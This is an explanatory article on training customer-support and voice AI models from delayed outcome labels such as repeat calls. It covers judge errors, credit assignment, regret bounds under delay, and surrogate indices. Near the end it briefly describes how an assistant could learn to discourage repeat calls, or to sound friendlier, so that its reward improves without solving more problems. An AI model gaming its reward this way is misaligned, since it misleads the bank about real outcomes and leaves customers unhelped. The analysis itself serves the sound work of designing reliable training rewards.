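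Only 20% of the conversations accepted because of the customer's reaction had succeeded. In one, a customer asked the agent to cancel all her upcoming flights. The agent didn't complete the task, but the customer didn't know that and thanked it. The judge read her reaction correctly and gave the conversation its top score with 0.99 confidence.

The larger agents that learned from reactions fell from completing 23% of test tasks to 4%. Those that learned from the database fell from 23% to 13%. With three runs each, the difference between 4% and 13% is not statistically significant. The gap was much clearer on airline tasks, where the agents trained on the database finished at 35% and those trained on reactions at 2%. There was no run without training to compare them with.

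The agents trained on the database learned only from genuine successes, so bad labels can't explain their decline. Kongsilp suggests that one cause may be unbalanced lessons, about three quarters of which came from airline tasks, where small models succeed most. A bank that trains only on solved calls could have the same problem if most of those calls are balance enquiries.

A delayed label would catch some of the failures that the customers missed. The customer with the uncancelled flights would probably contact the airline once she noticed, but perhaps weeks later, after a seven-day window had closed. The larger agents trained on 232 conversations that their customers seemed happy with, of which 47 had succeeded. If customers had returned at line A's rates, discarding the conversations that led to a return would have left about 94 failures and 43 successes. Failures would still have made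 up more than two thirds of the remaining conversations. 77% of the customers in failed conversations would have had to return to bring that share down to half.

Other failures might never lead to a repeat call. Before any training, the judge accepted 30% of the failed airline conversations but only 6% of the successful ones, so on those tasks a thank-you was evidence of failure. This may be partly because agents should refuse some airline requests, and customers don't usually thank an agent for refusing. Repeat calls could mislead in the same way, since a customer who is correctly refused a refund may call again hoping for a different answer, while one who wrongly receives a refund has no reason to.

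Kongsilp proposes learning from later actions such as returned goods, repeated requests and cancellations, reasoning that people don't act out of politeness. He notes that such behaviour is also a biased signal, and he did not test the idea.

### Spreading one label over a whole call

A label covers an entire call, but training has to change particular replies. The simplest approach is to give every part of the call the same reward, as Cai and colleagues do for every part of a maths answer. When the man calls back, the assistant's greeting then gets the same low reward as its three error messages. This problem shrinks over many calls, because the greeting occurs equally often in solved and failed calls, while a harmful reply occurs more often in failed ones.

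Learning from repeat calls takes many calls, though. Suppose a certain reply raises the chance of failure from 30% to 50%. At line A's rates, it lowers the chance of silence only from 80% to 72%. Even if the assistant used the reply at random, the bank would need about 430 calls with it and 430 without it to detect the effect reliably. If the bank knew the true outcomes, it would need only about 90 of each.

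Long calls can also dominate the training. If every turn counts equally, a failed call with 15 turns has five times the influence of a solved call with three. In his later experiments, Kongsilp spread the weight of each conversation across its steps so that long and short conversations counted equally.

A more precise method is to train a model that estimates the chance of resolution after each turn, and to credit each turn with the change in that estimate. In the man's call, the estimate might start at 0.70 and fall to 0.60, 0.40 and 0.20 after the three errors, so the second and third errors each get −0.20. His return the next day lowers the estimate to 0.04, and that drop can't be assigned to any one turn. The method also depends on the accuracy of the model's estimates. If the model scores a false confirmation as a true one, that turn will get a large positive credit.

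The turn just before the hang-up may not be the main cause. The man may have hung up at the third error because of the first two, and his return doesn't show which error mattered most. The bank can learn about the last turn only by comparing many calls that were alike until then. If the assistant randomly offers half of these callers a human agent and lets the other half try entering the number again, a difference in how often the two groups call again is evidence about the effects of those two replies, though it doesn't explain any individual hang-up.

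What callers say during the call is better evidence about earlier turns. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, judge each of a shopping agent's replies by the user's next message, such as a complaint that a product won't arrive today. The last reply has no next message, so they judge it by whether the user eventually bought something. They discard cases that a language model classifies as abandonment or a change of topic, because these provide little information about the recommendation. A phone company that did the same might discard many hang-ups, and those are the calls that need a delayed label.

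### What working systems train on

Nobody seems to have published results for a support or voice assistant trained on repeat contacts. The Genesys software described earlier trains on them only to route customers to human agents. T-Tech measured repeat contacts but did not include them in the training reward.

Purchases are the closest comparison. Zhang and colleagues trained a language model on logs from Jingyan, a shopping agent that the Chinese retailer JD.com uses. They kept about 7,000 sessions that ended in a purchase and rewarded the model for ranking the purchased product near the top of its list. On held-out sessions, the model ranked that product first 41% of the time, up from 27%. The tests only replayed old logs, so they don't show whether the trained model would sell more.

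A purchase is easier to learn from than a repeat call because it identifies a right answer. When the trained model produces a new list for an old session, the purchased product shows how good the list is. A repeat-call label shows that the old answer probably failed, but not what would have worked.

The content of the repeat call may fill that gap. In the missing-rent example, Friday's call shows that the assistant should have checked the landlord's account number on Monday. Zhang and colleagues do something similar within a conversation in their second stage of training. They give a copy of the model the user's next message and use that copy to guide the original model's reply, word by word. Another language model judged that the replies resolved the user's concern in 60% of test cases after both stages, up from 55% before them.

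A bank could give the teacher the transcript of the repeat call instead. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it would work only for callers who called again.

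## How the delay slows learning

The reward arrives late no matter how the bank derives it from repeat contacts. Until it arrives, the current version of the assistant keeps answering calls and repeating its mistakes.

### The timeline of one update

Suppose the bank waits seven days for repeat contacts. It then needs one day to match them to earlier calls, one to train a new version and one to test it. It releases new versions on Monday mornings, and version 10 is due on the 22nd.

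| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Monday 8th | Version 8 goes live |
| Thursday 11th | Last calls whose complete labels can reach version 10 |
| Monday 15th | Version 9 goes live |
| Thursday 18th | The window closes for calls made on the 11th |
| Friday 19th to Sunday 21st | Matching, training and testing |
| Monday 22nd | Version 10 goes live |

The newest complete labels used to train version 10 come from calls that version 8 answered in its first four days. Version 9 has been answering calls for a week, but the repeat-call windows for all those calls are still open. If version 8 introduced a fault that causes 50 extra failures a day, about 700 extra calls fail before a newly trained version can correct it. The bank could bring back version 7 sooner if it noticed a rise in early repeat calls, but it would also lose whatever version 8 did better.

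A call made on Friday the 12th just misses the cut-off for version 10 and has to wait for version 11 on the 29th. It therefore takes between 10 and 17 days for a call to influence a release. Other schedules give different results:

| Window | Releases | Newest complete labels come from |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Weekly | The version before the new one |
| 7 days | Weekly | Two versions before |
| 30 days | Weekly | Five versions before |
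| 7 days | Daily | Eleven versions before |

Daily releases shorten the average wait only from 13.5 days to 10.5. The bank can speed up training and testing with more computers, but it can't shorten the window without losing evidence.

Training a reward model on the labels avoids part of the delay, because the model can score version 9's conversations immediately. But its scores are reliable only for replies like those in version 8's calls. If version 9 has started texting callers a link, the reward model has no labelled examples of what callers do after receiving one.

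### The cost of delay in theory

Researchers measure the cost of slow learning as regret, the reward a learner loses by not using the best option from the start. Suppose an assistant chooses between two scripts for each call, one of which solves 70% of problems and the other 65%. Each call with the worse script then adds 0.05 to the expected regret. If *r*ₜ(*a*) is the reward that script *a* would earn on call *t*, and *a*ₜ is the script the assistant actually uses, the regret after *n* calls is:

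*R*(*n*) = max over *a* of [*r*₁(*a*) + … + *r*ₙ(*a*)] − [*r*₁(*a*₁) + … + *r*ₙ(*a*ₙ)]

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, worked out how much delay can add to regret. In stable conditions, each script keeps the same chance of success, so a label from any call with that script is as useful as a label from any other. Their method stores incoming labels in a separate queue for each script and feeds them to an ordinary learning algorithm designed for immediate feedback. When the algorithm needs a label and the queue is empty, the method keeps using the same script until one arrives. The expected regret is then at most:

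E[*R*(*n*)] ≤ E[*R*₀(*n*)] + the sum over scripts of Δ(*a*) × E[*G*(*a*)]

Here *R*₀(*n*) is the regret without delay, Δ(*a*) is how far script *a* falls short of the best one, and *G*(*a*) is the largest number of calls with script *a* that are awaiting labels at once. With 1,000 hang-ups a day and a 10-day delay, at most 10,000 calls are waiting. The delay therefore adds at most 0.05 × 10,000, or 500, unsolved calls, however long the assistant runs. That is at most 0.14% of the 365,000 calls in a year.

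The other setting is called adversarial, although nobody has to be working against the bank. It allows the rewards to change in any way at all, including the worst possible way for the learner. A label from last week may then be no guide to today's calls. For this case, the method runs many copies of the ordinary algorithm. Each copy chooses a script for one call and waits for that call's label before it chooses again. With a delay of *d* calls, the method needs *d* + 1 copies, and each one learns from only a small share of the calls. If the regret without delay is at most *f*(*n*), the regret with delay is at most:

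(*d* + 1) × *f*(*n* / (*d* + 1))

When *f*(*n*) grows with the square root of *n*, as it typically does, the bound with delay equals *f*(*n*) multiplied by √(*d* + 1). A delay of 10,000 calls therefore multiplies the bound by 100. If the bound without delay were exactly √*n*, this delay would raise it from about 600 unsolved calls a year to about 60,000.

These are upper limits. Joulani and colleagues gave matching lower limits only for learners that see what every option would have earned, whereas a bank sees only the result of the script it used. The delay could therefore slow the bank's learning by less than these limits.

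A phone line probably falls between the two settings, since conditions may hold for weeks and then change when the bank launches a product or raises a fee. As a rough guide, the delay adds the same number of unsolved calls again after each change that alters which script is best. With 12 such changes a year, the 500 extra unsolved calls would become 6,000.

### Returns that come after the cut-off

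In *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions*, Vernade, Cappé and Perchet (2017) study learning when some feedback arrives too late to count. Their model comes from online advertising. In one company's data, about 13% of purchases came more than two weeks after the ad was shown. They assume that the learner knows how long purchases take and that the delay is the same for every option.

For a phone line, let θ₁ be the return rate of the better script, θ₂ that of the worse one, and τ the share of returns that arrive before the cut-off. Their result implies that, in the long run, any consistently good learner must use the worse script at least this many times:

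log(*n*) / *D*(τθ₂, τθ₁)

The function *D* measures how easy it is to tell two rates apart:

*D*(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

Suppose the two scripts have return rates of 20% and 25%. If the cut-off excludes half of the returns, the bank sees rates of 10% and 12.5%, which are harder to tell apart, and the minimum number of calls with the worse script is 2.3 times as large. If the cut-off excludes only 13% of the returns, the minimum rises by 19%. If the bank eventually counts every return, the delay does not change the long-run minimum.

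Vernade and colleagues also show why a bank shouldn't update the assistant whenever a label arrives. In advertising, the only feedback is a purchase, so an algorithm that counted only ads with feedback would estimate a 100% purchase rate for each of them. On a phone line, repeat calls arrive within hours or days, but the bank can't label a call as apparently resolved until the window closes without one. An assistant trained on labels as they arrived would therefore learn only from apparent failures for the first week. The bank can avoid this by holding all labels until the window closes, or by using the delayed-feedback models described earlier.

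### Changes during the wait

Suppose the bank introduces new overdraft fees on the first of the month. It can update the figures in the assistant's documents immediately, but the first release trained on complete labels from calls about the new fees comes 10 to 17 days later. If fees changed every month, the assistant would rely on callers' reactions to explanations of the old fees for a third to more than half of each month.

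An outage can produce labels that are correct for the day of the call but harmful when the bank later uses them. While the bank's app is down, telling callers to try the app solves nothing, and many of them call back. By the time a model trained on those labels is released, the app is working again and the same advice may be the best available. Comparing calls from the same hour corrects for the general rise in repeat calls, but not for this error, because the outage changed which reply worked best. The bank should record the outage as a feature of each call so that the model can learn when the advice applies.

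Seasonal problems can end before their labels are ready. With a 30-day window, January calls about tax forms get their complete labels in February, when fewer people are asking. The bank should keep those calls for the following January if the forms haven't changed much.

Callers also learn how the assistant behaves. The workshop report *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which the search engine Bing deliberately made its results less relevant. Users at first put more effort into refining their queries, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often. A poor phone assistant might similarly cause more repeat calls at first and fewer later, as callers learn to visit a branch instead. The bank's repeat-call rate would then appear to improve in the second month because callers had lost trust in the assistant.

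The workshop's participants largely agreed that such reversals are rare. In one analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But the participants thought reversals were more likely for changes to the quality of content, which is probably the closest equivalent to changing the quality of an assistant's answers.

Early reactions can also make a change's effect look larger or smaller than it is without reversing it, so one platform excludes the first few days of each test. Doing the same on the bank's schedule would leave version 10 with few or no fully labelled calls from version 8, because only calls from version 8's first four days are fully labelled in time. A few days may also be too short, since most people phone their bank much less often than they use a website and may take much longer to get used to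 a new version.

### Predicting the late label from early signals

To shorten the wait, the bank can use a surrogate signal, an early measurement that predicts the delayed label:

1. Using old calls with complete labels, it trains a model to predict whether a caller will return within the window. The inputs could include the transcript and any return in the first 24 hours.
2. It applies the model to recent calls, converts the predictions into probabilities of failure and uses them for fast updates.
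3. As each window closes, it compares the prediction with what the caller did, then retrains the model.

If the signal arrived after one day and processing still took three, version 10 could learn from the first three days of version 9's calls, not only from version 8's.

*Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach on podcast recommendations at Spotify. The reward for recommending a show was the number of days a user listened to it in the 59 days after discovering it. The model learned from 200 older shows how early listening relates to later listening. It then used the listening so far to estimate the eventual reward for each of 200 new shows and the uncertainty of that estimate, and updated both every day. The two sets of shows contained 8.77 million listening histories in total. Eight days of listening explained half of the variation between shows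 in average reward, and a month explained 95%.

The researchers replayed the histories to simulate 180 days of recommendations, and repeated each simulation 10 times. A learner that waited for the full reward had to choose with almost no information for the first two months. Another, which judged shows only by whether users listened again the next day, did well for about a month, then stopped improving because next-day listening was a poor guide to long-term listening. The learner that used each day's data as it arrived did much better than both, and nearly as well as a hypothetical one that saw the full reward immediately.

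Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, extended this work with a new limit on regret, which falls as early observations reveal more about the eventual reward. A long delay therefore does less harm when the early signals are informative. They also simulated a catalogue in which a new show replaced an old one every day. Over 340 days, using the early data led to less than half the regret of either waiting for the eventual reward or relying on next-day listening. But the method did about as badly as waiting when it started without the patterns learned from older shows.

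Spotify then tested the method on hundreds of millions of users for two months. The existing system learned only from listeners who had discovered a show at least 60 days earlier. Compared with it, the new system increased listening days per recommendation shown by 7% overall and by more than 50% for recent releases. Spotify now uses the new system for podcast recommendations.

For a bank, a new script or version of the assistant would be the equivalent of a new show. The bank may have only a few earlier versions to learn from, so its early predictions would probably be less reliable than Spotify's. As with the advertising models, even a perfect forecast of repeat calls would miss silent failures.

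### When a surrogate is valid

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early outcomes into a single prediction of the late one. For a phone line, let *S* be the early signals, *X* what the bank knew before the call, and *Y* the delayed label, with *Y* = 1 for a return. The index is the expected label given this information:

Index = E[*Y* | *S*, *X*]

The bank would estimate this relationship from old calls, then compare the average index for two versions of the assistant. When Athey and colleagues applied the method to a job-training programme in California, they could estimate its effect on average employment over nine years from employment in the first six quarters. The standard errors were 35% smaller than if they had waited the full nine years.

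The method assumes that a treatment affects the late outcome only through the early signals. If *A* is the version of the assistant, then once the bank knows *S* and *X*, knowing *A* must not improve its prediction of *Y*:

*Y* ⊥ *A* | *S*, *X*

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists two further conditions. First, no unmeasured factor must influence both which version a caller gets and how the call turns out, which random assignment ensures. Second, the relationship between the early signals and the label must be the same in the old and new calls.

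A single sentence from the assistant can break the main assumption. Suppose that the early signal is whether a caller returns within a day, and that the old version has the same return rates as before: 14.6% within a day and 18% of the remaining callers later, for a total of 30%. The new version ends its calls by asking customers to allow three days. Only 5% now return within a day, but many others ring on day four, and the total is still 30%. The index for the new version is:

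0.05 + 0.95 × 0.18 = 0.22

The bank would expect the share of callers who call back to fall from 30% to 22%, although it hasn't changed. The estimate is too low because 26% of callers who haven't called back after a day now do so later, compared with 18% before. Adding the transcript to the early signals wouldn't necessarily help, because no old call contains the new sentence.

A surrogate can also mislead because something unmeasured affects both the early signal and the late label. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) addresses this problem, among others. For example, callers with difficult problems may both sound annoyed and call again. If a new version has a friendlier voice, fewer callers may sound annoyed, and the index will predict fewer repeat calls even if the assistant solves no more problems.

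In the worst case, the early signal improves while the late outcome gets worse, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. Sigerson and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment that removed some quality signals, including one against clickbait, from the ranking of some users' feeds. After a month, those users were more active on most measures, but after two years they were less active.

The workshop's participants preferred to learn surrogates from past experiments rather than ordinary records, but few platforms have run enough long experiments to do so. A bank with a seven-day window could accumulate experiments more quickly, completing about 50 a year if it randomly assigns callers to the old or new version at each weekly release.

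The bank would still have to separate real effects from chance. If one version happens to get more people who call often, its one-day and seven-day return rates will both be high, and the one-day rate will seem to predict the seven-day rate better than it does. The bank can avoid this by randomly splitting each version's callers in two, then comparing the one-day rate in one half with the seven-day rate in the other.

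Checking the surrogate for a new version takes relatively few calls. With 1,000 complete labels, the bank would easily notice that 30% of callers had returned when the index had predicted 22%. Until it has checked, it could limit an update based on the surrogate to a small share of callers.

*Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to AI agents that carry out tasks on websites and in simulated households. An agent can use a new lesson at its next step, but can carry it over to later tasks only after the lesson's predictions have held up in tasks other than the one it came from. With one of the two models tested, the agents completed 59.9% of web tasks and 84.0% of household tasks, versus 55.6% and 71.3% for the strongest alternative. Those agents could check a lesson against the next change on the screen, whereas a bank has to wait to see whether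 a customer calls again.

### Three uses of the late label

The bank can use the late label directly as a reward, as the target for a surrogate, or to audit a faster reward.

| Use | Age of the newest calls behind a weekly release | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reward | 10 days | Slow to correct mistakes |
| Target for a surrogate | 4 days | Can be wrong about new behaviour |
| Audit of a faster reward | 3 days | Errors can continue until the next audit |

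Learning directly from the delayed label is reasonable when callers return quickly and conditions are stable. For simple account questions, a two-day window may catch most repeat calls, and a surrogate for the label would save only a day while adding its own errors. This approach also requires enough calls, because a single label is weak evidence about any particular reply.

A surrogate is more useful when the window is long compared with the time between releases. For insurance claims with a 30-day window, complete labels describe a version five releases old. A surrogate based on the first few days could be useful despite its errors if it has accurately predicted the returns for several earlier versions. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a study of which customers a company should target, suggests that the choice of early measure matters. After the first month, estimates from a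 surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months, but choosing customers by short-term revenue alone did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice.

Using repeat calls as an audit makes most sense when the bank already has a faster, more direct measure of success. For example, if account records show whether the assistant froze a card, there is little reason to train on whether the customer calls back. Repeat calls can still reveal cases that measure misses, such as when a customer wanted to report fraud but only got a frozen card.

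Suppose the fast reward gives a group of calls a 95% chance of success, but 20% of the callers return. At line A's return rates, about 29% of those calls would have failed, rather than the 5% the fast reward implies. The bank should then find out why the fast reward is so far off before training on it again. Using return rates to audit the reward also gives the assistant less opportunity to learn to discourage repeat calls, because the return rate isn't part of its reward. That protection weakens if the bank keeps choosing the version of the assistant with the fewest returns.

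For most phone lines, an audit is the safest first step. It requires no change to the training reward, and it produces the complete labels the bank would need to build and test a surrogate later.
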